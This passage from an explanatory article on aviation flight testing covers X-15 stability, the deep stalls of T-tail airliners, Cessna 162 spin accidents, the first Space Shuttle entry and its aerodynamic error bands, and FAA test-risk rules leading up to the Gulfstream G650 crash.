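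At a high angle of attack, air piles up beneath the fuselage and thins out above it, so the lower fin becomes more powerful than the upper one. Because it sits below the axis about which the aircraft rolls, it turns sideslip into a roll in the wrong direction, towards the oncoming air. Day's formula for the aircraft's overall stability in this motion is

C* = C_n cos α − (Iz/Ix) × C_l sin α

Here C_n is the stability in yaw and α is the angle of attack. C_l is the roll due to sideslip, which is normally negative and adds to stability, but the lower fin made it positive. The X-15's yaw inertia Iz was 24 times its roll inertia Ix. At 12 degrees, 24 × sin α is about 5, so each unit of positive C_l cancelled about five units of C_n.

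The total was still positive, which made the fault easy to miss. The swings died away if the pilot left the stick alone, but grew if he corrected each bank with opposite aileron, as pilots normally do. At a high angle of attack, rolling the aircraft turns part of that angle into sideslip, and on the X-15 the sideslip then rolled it further, so every correction overshot. A specially modified F-100C later demonstrated both behaviors in flight.

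Art Tweedy, an engineer at North American, found a way to fly the simulator despite this. He ignored the bank angle and gave a sharp sideways pulse each time the sideslip needle swung through zero. Two pilots became very good at it and regarded it as a backup in case the roll damper failed. Others never mastered it, and Day compares it to juggling, in which a distraction can ruin everything.

Day preferred to remove the cause. On the simulator, he changed C_l from positive to an assumed negative value to represent an X-15 without the movable part of its lower fin, and the descents became controllable even with the dampers off. Because the negative value was a guess, his team then used the few wind-tunnel measurements available for that shape and got the same result.

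On 4 October 1961 Robert Rushworth flew the X-15 without the lower rudder for the first time. The short flight reached only Mach 4.3, and its data confirmed that the aircraft was stable enough in yaw and that C_l was negative, as predicted. The team still spent 11 months collecting more tunnel data before management accepted the change as a safety improvement. After flight 69, on 28 September 1962, all 130 remaining flights used the new configuration.

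## Stall and spin testing: the BAC One-Eleven and the Cessna 162

The X-2's pilots could keep their ailerons working by holding the nose down. Once an aircraft has stalled, its pilot may be unable to get the nose down. In 1963, seven people died this way in the prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British airliner. In 2008 and 2009, Cessna lost two prototypes of its 162 light aircraft in spins. The One-Eleven's crew had already completed four stalls safely on the same flight, and the first Cessna's pilot had already completed seven spins.

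### Past the stall

A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack until the airflow separates from the upper surface. Lift then falls and drag rises. This is a stall, and it usually happens at 15 to 20 degrees.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Stall Considerations for Transport Aircraft* (1991) explains that a stalled wing may have to return to an angle of attack well below the one at which it stalled before the air follows its surface again. Lift at a given angle therefore depends on whether the angle has been rising or falling. Repeated tests may also give different results. In wind-tunnel tests in 1958, maximum lift varied over a range of up to 10 per cent, enough to shift the stalling speed by about 5 per cent.

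If one wing stalls first, it drops. The downward motion raises its angle of attack, which on a stalled wing reduces lift further and adds drag, so the aircraft keeps rolling and yawing towards that wing as it falls. A departure can turn into a sustained rotation, or spin, as Apt's did in about a second.

In an ordinary spin the nose points steeply down, but in a flat spin it stays near the horizon and the air strikes the aircraft from almost directly below. As in roll coupling, centrifugal force acts on the heavy nose and tail, and here it helps keep the aircraft flat. The horizontal tail may also shield the rudder from the air, which leaves the pilot with little means of stopping the rotation.

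An aircraft can also be trapped in a stall without spinning. Shevell (1966), in *Aerodynamic Design Features of the DC-9*, defines a deep stall as one at an angle of attack above 25 degrees, though designers worried about the range from about 35 to 50 degrees. A deep stall is "locked-in" if the aircraft is stable in it and no movement of the controls will bring the aircraft out.

Small steps help less in stall testing because the pilot can't stop at every angle of attack. A crew can fly at 12 degrees, then 13, then 14, but if the aircraft pitches up on its own from 20 degrees to 40, they can't measure its behaviour at 25 and turn back.

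### How a T-tail can trap an aircraft

The One-Eleven had a T-tail, with the horizontal surface on top of the fin, and an engine on each side of the rear fuselage. In normal flight, a high tail works well because it sits in undisturbed air above the wing's wake. At a high angle of attack, the wake of the stalled wing rises relative to the fuselage and covers the tail.

For each elevator setting, an aircraft normally settles at one angle of attack. If something raises the angle, the tail pushes the nose back down. Taylor and Ray (1965), in *A Systematic Study of the Factors Contributing to Post-Stall Longitudinal Stability*, express the tail's nose-down moment as a factor for its size and position, multiplied by

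η × (α − ε + i)

α is the aircraft's angle of attack, and ε is the angle by which the wing deflects the air downwards before it reaches the tail. The angle i allows for how the wing and tail are mounted, and η is the tail's efficiency, which is 1 in clean air. Before the stall, η barely changes, so the nose-down moment grows as α rises. Past the stall, η can fall faster than the term in brackets grows, so the moment shrinks when the aircraft needs more of it. In the NASA tests, a low tail kept about 70 per cent of its normal efficiency at 35 degrees, while a T-tail kept about 30 per cent.

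Shevell, who worked on the DC-9 at Douglas, gives wind-tunnel results for a T-tail model with a locked-in deep stall. Just past the stall, the model tended to pitch down over a narrow range of angles of attack. This tendency weakened above about 22 degrees, and from about 32 degrees the model tended to pitch up. Above 42 degrees it became stable again, and the elevator was by then too weak to push the nose down. The engine housings, or nacelles, were partly responsible, because the tail entered their wake as it began to emerge from the wing's. Without the nacelles, the model became stable beyond 28 degrees and showed no locked-in stall.

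### The fifth stall of 22 October 1963

The One-Eleven prototype took off from Wisley in southern England at 10:17 on its 53rd test flight, carrying three test pilots and four engineers. The crew was to stall it in every configuration with the centre of gravity at 38 per cent of the mean wing chord, the furthest aft position yet allowed. By 10:35 they had made four stalls with the flaps and undercarriage up, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary of the official report.

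They then lowered the flaps and began a fifth stall at between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident BAC One-Eleven 200AB G-ASHG, Tuesday 22 October 1963* gives the flap setting as 8 degrees. The approach to the stall seems to have been normal. When the pilot pushed the control column forward, the elevators responded at first, but then floated to the fully up position against a strong push.

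The One-Eleven's pilots moved the elevators through servo tabs, small surfaces on the elevators' trailing edges that use the force of the airflow to move them. In a deep stall, air from below pushes the elevators up, and the tabs can produce little force to oppose it because the air around them is slow and disturbed.

The aircraft fell at about 180 feet per second with its fuselage almost level. At that rate, the crew had well over a minute before impact. At one point they applied full power, which pitched the nose up sharply. When they took the power off, the nose dropped and the aircraft settled back into its level attitude. It slid only about 70 feet along the ground before it exploded, and all seven people on board died.

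The investigators concluded that the aircraft's natural tendency to pitch down just past the stall was too weak to offset the increase in angle of attack caused by the loss of lift. The angle can grow even if the nose stays still. For example, if a hypothetical aircraft flying at 200 feet per second loses a fifth of its lift, it accelerates downwards at 0.2 g, or 6.4 feet per second squared. After one second it is sinking at 6.4 feet per second, so the air meets it from 6.4/200 radians lower, or nearly 2 degrees. The nose must therefore drop at nearly 2 degrees per second to keep the angle of attack constant. If it drops more slowly, the angle increases, more of the wing stalls, and the aircraft sinks faster. In the fifth stall, the angle became too large for the elevators to bring the nose down.

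The crew had been testing stalls at different centre of gravity positions, a sensible form of build-up. Moving the centre of gravity aft makes it harder to pitch the nose down, and Shevell found that this effect was very strong on the DC-9. With the centre of gravity in the middle of its range, the pilot could not reach the extreme angles even with the elevator fully up. If the One-Eleven behaved similarly, earlier stalls with the weight further forward would have given little sign of the danger.

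### What wind tunnels had shown

Shevell writes that engineers had known for some time that certain T-tail designs became unstable well beyond the stall. But Taylor and Ray explain that the existing guidance on tail placement came from tests that mostly ended a few degrees past the stall and did not account for nacelles on the rear fuselage. Such tests would have missed the danger, because Shevell's model tended to pitch nose-up only at an angle of attack of about 32 degrees and locked into the stall only with its nacelles on.

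Designers stopped early because airliners almost never stall outside tests, and a sensible pilot recovers as soon as the stall is obvious. This reasoning assumed that a pilot who reacts correctly can keep the aircraft close to the stalling angle. The One-Eleven's crew reacted correctly, but the aircraft continued to a much higher angle of attack.

BAC replaced the servo-tab elevators with fully powered ones, altered the wing's leading edge and installed a stick pusher, according to a post in the pilots' forum thread *One-Eleven crashes*. A stick pusher forces the control column forward when the angle of attack gets too high. The powered elevators gave the pilot a better chance of getting out of a deep stall, and the pusher was meant to prevent one. Flying notes that an aircraft with such a device can still be prone to deep stall if the device fails.

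For further stall tests, BAC fitted another One-Eleven with a tail parachute and modified its thrust reversers to help push the nose down. On 20 August 1964, while recovering from an approach to the stall, its pilot thought the elevators were responding abnormally, concluded that he was in a deep stall, and released the parachute. The aircraft was in fact flying at 225 knots with an angle of attack of 6 degrees. The parachute's drag made it descend, and his repeated use of the reversers strengthened his belief that it had stalled. He landed with the wheels up on rough grassland, and none of the four people on board was hurt. Aviation Safety Network reports that the flight could have continued normally if he had jettisoned the parachute.

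Taylor and Ray point out that a deep-stalled aircraft may be nearly level while it falls, so the attitude indicator can mislead the pilot. In this case, the airspeed and angle of attack were plainly normal. Ten months after the first crash, the pilot was probably primed to expect a deep stall, even though the centre of gravity was as far forward as BAC then allowed, which should have made one least likely.

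### The DC-9, a T-tail that flew 1,800 test stalls

Douglas was developing the DC-9, which had the same general layout, when the One-Eleven crashed. Douglas engineers decided that a pilot must be able to recover from any angle of attack, even one that seemed almost impossible to reach. Early wind-tunnel tests showed that the design did not meet this requirement with the center of gravity furthest aft.

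The DC-9's engineers increased the span of the horizontal tail by about 20 per cent, which put its tips in faster air, and added a small fin under each wing that produces a vortex near the stall and helps pitch the aircraft down. The elevators relied on tabs, which lost much of their power above about 30 degrees, so the engineers added a hydraulic system that helps drive the elevators down if the pilot pushes hard enough.

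Crews then made over 1,800 stalls, reaching an angle of attack of 28 degrees with the weight fully aft. Shevell says the aircraft's pitching matched the simulator very well. But the crews stopped short of the 35-to-50-degree region, so the claim that a DC-9 could recover from there rested on wind-tunnel data and calculation. Douglas had good reason not to check it in flight, because an error could have killed another crew. The tests also revealed that the aircraft rolled suddenly to one side in most early stalls, sometimes by 30 degrees before the pilot could stop it. The engineers cured this by making the inner part of the wing stall first.

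### Building up a spin test

Spin tests begin with models. In a vertical wind tunnel, air blows upwards as fast as the model falls, which keeps the spinning model in front of a camera while engineers move its controls remotely. As well as the right shape, a 1/16-scale model must have 1/4,096 (1/16³) of the aircraft's mass and about a millionth (1/16⁵) of its moments of inertia, if the tunnel air is as dense as the air the aircraft flies in. It then falls at a quarter of the aircraft's speed and spins four times as fast.

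In a rotary test, a motor turns a model at a fixed rate while instruments measure the forces and moments on it. Engineers repeat this at many angles and rates, then calculate which combinations make all the moments cancel. Each of these is a possible steady spin. They can then check whether applying full recovery controls would upset the balance. Both methods have weaknesses, because air can separate differently from a small, slow model than from the full-size aircraft, and tests often omit propeller wash.

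In flight, the pilot starts high, with the weight forward and the power off, and recovers at the first sign of rotation. Later spins last one turn, then two, and so on. The extra turns are needed because a spin can take time to settle, and a recovery that works after one turn may not work after three. The team sets a minimum altitude at which the pilot must stop trying to recover with the controls and deploy the recovery parachute, and a lower one for bailing out. In a stall soon after take-off, the aircraft is too low for the pilot to do either.

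A traditional spin parachute is attached to the tail. Its drag slows the rotation and pulls the tail up, which lowers the nose. The pilot then releases the parachute and flies home. Some light aircraft instead carry a ballistic parachute. A rocket pulls it out, and it lowers the whole aircraft to the ground.

Spin tests cover so many combinations of conditions that it is hard to approach the worst one in small steps. Three centre of gravity positions, three flap settings, three aileron positions and three ways of entering the spin, each with power on or off and to the left or right, make 324 combinations. Aileron position alone can change the spin a great deal. Ragheb and Selig (2013) measured a roll rate of 235 degrees per second in spins of a testbed aircraft with the ailerons neutral. Deflecting the ailerons against the spin reduced the roll rate by 20 per cent but raised the nose by 10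 degrees, which made the spin flatter.

The Aviat A-1C-200, a light aircraft, crashed after such a change. General Aviation News' *Flight test ends in crash* (2022) reports that its pilot had completed seven power-on spins, none of which showed any tendency to become flat. For the accident spin, the aircraft was heavy, with its weight aft, and the ailerons were set against the turn. After one turn, the nose was unusually high.

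Recovering from seven spins is weak evidence of safety, even if conditions stay the same. If each spin had a 35 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, a pilot would have about a 5 per cent chance of recovering from seven in a row. Those recoveries are even weaker evidence about a spin with a different loading and different controls.

### Two Cessna 162s

The 162 SkyCatcher was a two-seat light sport aircraft, a US category with simpler approval rules than those for most other aircraft. On 18 September 2008 its test pilot planned 16 spins in four configurations. He completed the first set of four and three of the second. AVweb's *SkyCatcher Crash Update* reports that he entered the next spin from a stall with the power on and the controls crossed (rudder one way, aileron the other), and that the spin went flat.

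The spin began at 10,000 feet, and the pilot's recovery inputs did not stop it. He fired the ballistic parachute at 6,000 feet, the planned minimum altitude. The rocket ignited but failed to pull the parachute from its canister, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) narrative in RecallCheck's *CESSNA AIRCRAFT CO E162*. The steel cable connecting the rocket to the parachute had broken, probably after it caught on part of the flap control system. Video from a chase aircraft also suggested that the rocket had left at too sharp an angle to the canister. The 6,000-foot minimum left the pilot enough height to jettison the door, jump and land unhurt under his own parachute.

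Cessna at first expected no design changes. When it went back to Bihrle Research, which had processed its wind-tunnel data, the engineers found that the original tests had not included a stall with power on. When they added the effects of power, their calculations reproduced what the pilot had described. Cessna then chose a larger, less swept fin. Its project engineer told FlightGlobal that the new design showed no unrecoverable spins, but also said that wind-tunnel data reduces risk without eliminating it.

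*Cessna puts new tail on SkyCatcher* (Marsh, January 2009) attributed the finding to wind-tunnel tests. FlightGlobal reported more specifically that Cessna had used data from the original test. If so, the evidence for the new tail was largely a recalculation, and the YF-102 team had found that making a model match a known accident is easier than predicting the next one.

On 19 March 2009, the second 162, which had the larger tail, was flying with its weight fully aft when it entered a spin to the left that the pilot called "uncontrollable". The light-sport blog post *WE'RE STILL IN KANSAS, TOTO!* (2009) says this spin also began with power on and crossed controls, and was one of more than 500 planned combinations.

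This time the pilot followed a briefed limit of three turns and then fired the parachute, which opened. Cessna had modified it so that he could release it and keep flying. But the NTSB found that the aircraft kept spinning under the parachute and twisted its straps, so the release did not work, according to Aviation Safety Network's summary of the report. The pilot stayed aboard and reached the ground unhurt. The wind then dragged the aircraft more than half a mile into a fence and turned it over, according to AVweb's *Unrecoverable Spin Led To Skycatcher Loss*.

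The NTSB gave the failed release as the probable cause, which explains the damage on the ground but not the spin. To address the spin, Cessna later enlarged the rudder and reduced the travel of the elevator and ailerons. A larger rudder can oppose the rotation more strongly, less elevator travel makes it harder to hold the wing at a high angle of attack, and less aileron travel limits how far the pilot can cross the controls. AVweb's *Skycatcher Deliveries Delayed* put the delay from these changes at six to ten months.

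A reviewer for Smithsonian Magazine later found on an orientation flight that a production 162 could fly close to a full stall without dropping a wing. That is encouraging for normal flying, but the flight was much gentler than a power-on, cross-controlled spin with the weight fully aft.

### Stable flight at 70 degrees

NASA's High Alpha Research Vehicle, a modified F/A-18 fighter, flew under control well past its normal stalling angle. Its flights ran from 1987 to 1996. The pilots William Dana and Ed Schneider finished expanding its envelope in February 1992, having raised the maximum angle of attack for stable flight from 55 degrees to about 70. The aircraft could also roll quickly at 65 degrees.

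Thrust vectoring made this possible. Vanes behind the engines deflected the exhaust, and the flight computer moved them together with the control surfaces. An elevator's force depends on the air reaching it, and Shevell measured losses of up to 80 per cent in dynamic pressure at a T-tail at an angle of attack of around 35 degrees. Deflected exhaust pushes on the aircraft regardless of the airflow around the tail. For illustration, turning 20,000 pounds of thrust by 10 degrees produces a sideways or vertical force of about 3,500 pounds at the back of the aircraft. Without vectoring, controlled rolls would have been nearly impossible above 35 degrees.

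With that force available, the pilot can raise the angle of attack in steps, holding the aircraft at each new angle, measuring its response and then lowering the nose. This protection depends on the engines continuing to run in badly disturbed air. In a later phase, NASA also fitted movable strakes to the nose. These steer the aircraft by changing the vortices that form there, and the nose remains in clean air when the wing's wake covers the tail.

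## The Space Shuttle's first orbital flight, 1981

John Young and Robert Crippen could not pause at each new condition, as the High Alpha vehicle's pilots could, when they brought the Space Shuttle *Columbia* back from its first orbital flight on 14 April 1981. They entered the atmosphere at about Mach 25 and landed half an hour later, having flown through almost the whole envelope for the first time.

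### From Mach 0.56 to orbit in one step

The orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, went up on rockets and came back as a glider. *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle Orbiter* explains that a launch committed it to the complete flight, so NASA could not expand the envelope step by step. The designers needed aerodynamic predictions from Mach 0.2 to Mach 27, at angles of attack from near zero to 40 degrees.

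The means of control also changed on the way down. At first the air was too thin for control surfaces, so small jets turned the orbiter. As the air thickened, hinged surfaces on the wing's trailing edge, called elevons, took over pitch and roll. The rudder did not come into use until the orbiter had slowed to Mach 3.5.

NASA could have made the first flight without a crew. Wallace, Austin and colleagues note in *The Space Shuttle Launch Vehicle Aerodynamic Verification Challenges* that earlier launch vehicles had flown uncrewed tests. An uncrewed flight would have avoided the risk to a crew, but it would have been just as large a step beyond the conditions already tested.

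NASA did test the Shuttle incrementally at low speeds. In 1977 it carried a test orbiter on top of a Boeing 747, first without a crew in the orbiter and then with one. According to NASA, the crewed orbiter then separated from the 747 and glided to a landing five times, the last two without the tail cone that had smoothed the airflow. Wind-tunnel results generally agreed well with these flights, but the comparison covered only Mach 0.41 to 0.56.

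### Error bands in place of test points

For the rest, NASA relied mainly on wind tunnels. By the first launch, engineers had built 101 models and tested them for about 46,000 hours, including about 24,900 on the orbiter alone. Young and colleagues believe the Shuttle was the first winged vehicle whose designers systematically worked out how wrong their aerodynamic predictions might be.

The narrower of the engineers' two error bands, which they called "tolerances", came from repeating tests with different models, tunnels and teams. In one comparison at transonic speeds, the lowest and highest values of the pitching-moment coefficient differed by about 0.006. This coefficient is the pitching moment divided by the product of dynamic pressure, wing area and average wing chord. The engineers took this scatter between tests as the smallest error they should expect.

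The wider band, called "variations", was an estimate of the largest error. The engineers set it by comparing predictions with flight results for earlier aircraft of roughly similar shape, including the XB-70, the X-15 and the B-58. For pitching moment, these comparisons stopped below Mach 3. At higher speeds the team usually multiplied the wind-tunnel scatter by 1.5.

Comparing results from different wind tunnels cannot reveal an error that all the tunnels share. The engineers knew of one possible source of such an error. Air behind the shock wave of a returning spacecraft gets hot enough for its molecules to break apart, and no tunnel could fully reproduce this. Calculations in 1974 indicated that the effect would push the nose up, but the computer programs could not handle the orbiter's full shape. The team therefore kept its prediction and widened the uncertainty band on the nose-up side.

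### Flying the worst combinations

Nine coefficients described how sideslip, ailerons and rudder affected the orbiter's roll, yaw and sideways force. Setting each to either end of its uncertainty band gave 2⁹, or 512, combinations at every flight condition. The team chose 26 sets of errors that looked dangerous and had pilots fly them in almost 600 simulator runs, according to Gamble, Cooke and colleagues in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties; and Flight Test Verification*. It then concentrated on seven of the sets.

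The original control system used the ailerons to start each bank, but in the runs some combinations near Mach 5 caused lateral control problems related to the control reversal Apt had experienced in the X-2. The engineers therefore switched to side-firing jets to start each bank and used the ailerons to coordinate it until the rudder became effective.

Formal testing of the complete guidance and control system began in September 1979. The team stopped after 35 runs, having found 41 software anomalies, 21 of them in flight control. Loose heat-shield tiles had already delayed the launch, which gave the engineers time for a major review. In August and September 1980 they repeated the tests and found 16 anomalies, most of them minor.

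If the system failed with the wide error band, the team tried the narrow one. A failure there required a redesign. If the system passed with the narrow band, managers could accept the remaining risk, and they did so in one case. The orbiter was at risk if it had low yaw stability and met strong winds near Mach 5, but the winds expected in April were milder than those in the test. The decision was reasonable for one April flight, but it did not clear the orbiter for other seasons.

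The bands could also be wrong. In January 1980, engineers at NASA's Langley centre were doing separate research at high angles of attack when they found that yaw stability at Mach 6 differed greatly from the official prediction. In earlier tests, engineers had mostly set the model at 2 degrees of sideslip, and never less than 1, and had assumed that the forces grew in proportion to the angle. In some conditions, this was true only within half a degree. Simulations with the new data showed that the orbiter could lose control while reversing its bank near Mach 6, so NASA changed the entry path to avoid a reversal there. Engineers found the error partly by luck, and it suggests that small steps matter in wind-tunnel tests too.

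### A gentle first entry

NASA made the first flight as undemanding as it could. NASA's *STS 001 Press Kit* lists no payload in the cargo bay. The designers wanted the orbiter to fly with its centre of gravity anywhere from 65 to 67.5 per cent of the way along its reference length, a range of 32 inches. For this flight they chose 66.7 per cent, where simulations showed the best compromise between pitch trim and control in roll and yaw. They also kept the angle of attack above 15 degrees until the orbiter had slowed to Mach 3.5, limited dynamic pressure around Mach 2, and planned no test manoeuvres during entry. The revised descent plan in *STS-1 operational flight profile. Volume 5* increased the temperature margins for the elevons and body flap.

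The crew could take over the steering, and did so late in the entry. If jets failed, the flight rules required them to make the bank reversals near Mach 6 by hand, rolling more slowly than the automatic system would. They still needed the computers when steering by hand, because the orbiter was not stable enough to manoeuvre safely without them. They also could not stop the entry to investigate anything unexpected.

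### The sideslip and the body flap

The orbiter first behaved unexpectedly in its first bank, when it swung to 4 degrees of sideslip instead of the 1 degree that simulations had predicted. The oscillation then died away. Young and colleagues traced it to the side-firing jets, whose exhaust disturbs the air flowing past the orbiter. Engineers had overestimated the rolling moment that this disturbance produces.

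The larger error was in pitch. Engineers first intended the body flap, a panel below the main engines, as a heat shield and later made it the main pitch trim. The computer moved the flap to keep the elevons close to a planned angle. If the nose tended to rise, the elevons moved down to hold it, and the flap then moved down too until the elevons could return to their planned angle.

*Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) gives the nose-up error as about 0.03 in the pitching-moment coefficient. That was five times the scatter in the transonic tunnel comparison. The flap had to go down about twice as far as expected. At Mach 23.7 and an angle of attack of 39.4 degrees, it was deflected 15.97 degrees, which implies that the engineers had expected about 8.

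In their preflight trim calculations, Gamble and colleagues had used 16.3 degrees down and 11.7 degrees up as the flap's limits. The flap was now within a third of a degree of that downward limit. The mechanism allowed about 22.5 degrees, so the flap still had room to move, but it was deep in the hot airflow at an angle nobody had planned for.

Young and colleagues express the same error as a distance. Above Mach 10, the point where the air forces balanced was up to 0.7 per cent of the reference length, or about 9 inches, further forward than predicted. They call this "well outside" even the wider error band. The engineers had predicted the direction of the hot-air effect but not its size.

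Near the speed of sound, the pitch error reversed and the nose tended to drop. Gamble and colleagues list the flap reaching its upper limit among the first flight's anomalies. The elevons had to move further up than planned to compensate.

Other predictions were more accurate. NASA's *STS-1 Symposium Presentation Material* (1981) reports that the boosters separated 10,457 feet higher than predicted, just within the 11,500-foot allowance that excluded wind uncertainty. Columbia landed about 3,000 feet beyond the planned point, partly because it had less drag than expected. It stopped 15,046 feet past the runway threshold, on a dry lakebed with plenty of room. The review estimated that moderate braking could have stopped it at 12,500 feet. Stability and control matched the predictions well over most of the entry.

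### Why the nose rose

Brauckmann and colleagues later tested the hot-air explanation directly. The explanation depends on the ratio of specific heats, γ, which affects how quickly a gas loses pressure as it expands. γ is 1.4 in cool air, but computations for the Shuttle's entry gave about 1.14 close to the orbiter's underside. Towards the tail, the underside curves away from the flow, so the air expands. With a lower γ, the pressure there falls further, so the rear of the orbiter gets less lift and the nose rises.

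To reproduce this without the heat, the team used a tunnel filled with carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas whose γ behind the shock wave is around 1.15. Compared with air at the same Mach number, the gas raised the pitching-moment coefficient by 0.029 with the flap level and 0.027 with it 16.3 degrees down. These increases are very close to the error in flight. Helium, with a γ of 1.67, shifted the result in the opposite direction, as expected if the explanation is correct.

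Computation also supported it, but less clearly. The calculated shift was 0.028 with the flap down but 0.040 with it level, because the program calculated that the flap would be more effective in flight than in a wind tunnel. An analysis of the early flights had found that the flap worked about as predicted, and Brauckmann and colleagues did not resolve this disagreement. In *Navier-Stokes Simulations of Orbiter Aerodynamic Characteristics Including Pitch Trim and Body Flap*, Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene (1994) calculated the flap angle to within 10 per cent, although they already knew the correct angle.

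Young and colleagues say that neither wind tunnels nor theory could accurately predict such effects before the flight. That may be a little generous to the programme, because Brauckmann and colleagues cite a 1969 NASA report on using the same heavy gas to simulate these effects on blunt vehicles.

### Narrowing the bands on later flights

After the first flight, NASA could return to the more familiar method of increasing stresses gradually. It describes the four orbital test flights as careful increments, each adding a planned amount of structural and thermal stress. The June 1981 review proposed a new elevon schedule to relieve the flap. On the second flight, with the elevons 1.7 degrees down at Mach 24.3, the flap was deflected 14.9 degrees.

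The test manoeuvres also began on the second flight. A pilot's stick input was a poor way to measure the orbiter, because the control system immediately moved several surfaces to cancel the motion. Engineers therefore programmed the computer to send short, exact pulses to a chosen surface or jet. The crew could stop the pulses by moving the stick. Before each flight, the engineers simulated the manoeuvres with the worst remaining errors.

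Progress was slow because each entry allowed only one manoeuvre at a given condition. The second flight had 25 manoeuvres, but NASA then cut the number to between eight and ten to reduce the crew's workload, and the planned programme grew from ten flights to 17.

The engineers planned to prepare in steps for flights with the centre of gravity further forward. A nose-heavy orbiter needs its elevons further up, where the ailerons' effect was uncertain. On successive flights, the crew would raise the elevons a little more and balance the orbiter with the flap instead of moving weight. This would test the control settings for a forward centre of gravity before the orbiter carried a payload that required one.

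By the fourth flight, the engineers had consistent measurements of the side-firing jets, which were stronger in yaw than predicted. They narrowed that error band and moved the forward limit before the sixth flight, which allowed the loads planned for the seventh and ninth. NASA had begun operational service with the fifth flight, in November 1982, while the tests continued.

### How much the margins mattered

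The flap result suggests that the cautious choice to load the orbiter with its centre of gravity at 66.7 per cent kept a bad prediction from becoming a heating problem or worse. About 8 degrees of extra flap offset an error equivalent to a 9-inch shift in the centre of gravity. At the same rate, the remaining 6.5 degrees would have offset about 7 more inches. At its rear design limit, the centre of gravity would have been 10 inches further back, and the flap alone could not have balanced the orbiter. The elevons could probably have made up the difference, but only by moving further into the hot flow. This estimate is rough because a flap's force does not increase evenly with angle.

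The pitch error fell outside the error bands, but the bands still helped indirectly because they had led the designers to leave spare control power. Gamble and colleagues concluded from the early flights that the bands were not overly conservative, because most coefficients differed from their predictions by about as much as the bands allowed somewhere in the entry. A control system tuned only to the best estimates would have needed luck to handle such differences.

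It was also fortunate that the largest error was in pitch, where the flap and elevons could correct it steadily and automatically. An equally large error in yaw near Mach 5, where the simulations had already found trouble with errors within the bands, might have left the crew unable to recover.

None of this analysis dealt with damage. SSVEO (2003), a list of flight anomalies from NASA's Shuttle engineering office, records that about 16 pieces of heat-shield tile came off an engine pod during the first ascent. Workers had weakened the tiles by cutting them in place with a dull plastic knife. Columbia could survive the loss of those pieces because of where they were. On 1 February 2003, at the end of its 28th mission, Columbia broke up during entry and all seven people on board died. Foam from the external tank had broken a hole in the leading edge of its left wing during launch.

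## Who may stop a test: the Gulfstream G650 accident, 2011

Before Columbia's first flight, managers knowingly accepted one remaining risk, strong winds near Mach 5. Flight-test organisations have written rules on who may accept such a risk and who may stop a test that proves more dangerous than expected. Gulfstream had such rules in April 2011, when its new G650 business jet crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The aircraft had stalled close to the ground in two earlier tests, and Gulfstream had explained both events as something other than a stall.

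### From test plan to permission to fly

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out its current rules for certification flights in *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021). The first version followed a fatal accident involving an FAA flight tester in 1996, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee talk *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*.

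For each manoeuvre in a test plan, the team fills in a test hazard analysis sheet describing what could go wrong. The FAA's example is a test of minimum control speed, the lowest speed at which a pilot can keep the aircraft straight after an engine fails. The hazard is loss of control, one cause is a stall at low altitude, and the effect is a crash that kills the crew. The precautions include finishing the stall tests first, setting a minimum altitude and carrying as few people as possible. The emergency action is to lower the angle of attack, gain speed and reduce power as needed, because thrust from the working engine turns the aircraft.

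The team then rates the risk on a grid of severity and likelihood.

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Avoid | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Hazardous | Avoid | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Major | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Minor | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| No safety effect | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

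In the FAA's example, loss of control would be catastrophic and its likelihood is "occasional", so the test is high-risk. The likelihoods are judgements, not calculated probabilities.

The project's pilot or engineer may approve the plan for a low-risk test. A medium-risk plan needs approval from a flight safety officer, or from another pilot or engineer who did not help write it. Only a manager may approve a high-risk plan, and a manager who is going to fly the test must leave the decision to another manager. The FAA bases the level of approval on the risk before precautions, so a team can't avoid the need for senior approval by adding precautions.

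For medium- and high-risk tests, the FAA prefers to hold a safety review board, a meeting to examine the test plan before the flight. It recommends inviting experienced people from outside the project, because they may notice what the team has missed. However, only the manager accepting the risk and the assigned crew must attend, so the board's independence depends largely on who else comes.

Far more people may stop a test than may approve one. The crew agrees on the criteria for a "knock it off" call before the flight, but any crew member in the air or on the ground may still make one. If a test proves riskier than expected, the team must stop and reassess it before trying again. Similarly, under the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, quoted in the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), crews must stop after any unexpected result until they have analysed and explained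 it.

Some organisations pause after every step, even if nothing unusual has happened. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval* describes a European manufacturer where a group of senior pilots and engineers, two of them from an air force test centre, reviews the data from each flight that expands the envelope. The director of flight test then decides whether to take the next step.

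The FAA's rules apply to certification flights. Manufacturers run the development flights that come first, and the FAA has little control over them. Gulfstream's staff said they used an earlier version of the FAA's risk process for both kinds of flight.

### The twelfth take-off

The Roswell tests measured how much runway the G650 needed to take off, including when an engine failed. Gulfstream had guaranteed customers that 6,000 feet would be enough at sea level. To simulate a failure, the copilot pulled one engine back to idle as the aircraft accelerated, and the pilot raised the nose at a set speed. The aircraft was supposed to be flying at its take-off safety speed, V2, by the time it was 35 feet up. A lower V2 shortens the take-off, but the wing then needs a higher angle of attack to carry the aircraft's weight.

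On 2 April 2011 the crew made 11 take-offs, some with both engines and some with one at idle. Each time, the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots too fast as it passed 35 feet. The target for the twelfth was 135 knots. The copilot idled the right engine at 105 knots, and the pilot began to raise the nose at about 127. On most of the earlier runs he had paused with the nose up 9 degrees, but this time he kept raising it.

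The right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground, at an angle of attack of 11.2 degrees. A wing stalls at a lower angle near the ground than in free air. Gulfstream knew this, but had predicted a stall at 13.1 degrees and set the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning, to start at 12.3. The shaker therefore started 1.7 seconds after the stall. By then the aircraft was already rolling to the right against the pilot's control inputs, and its wingtip hit the runway about half a second later.

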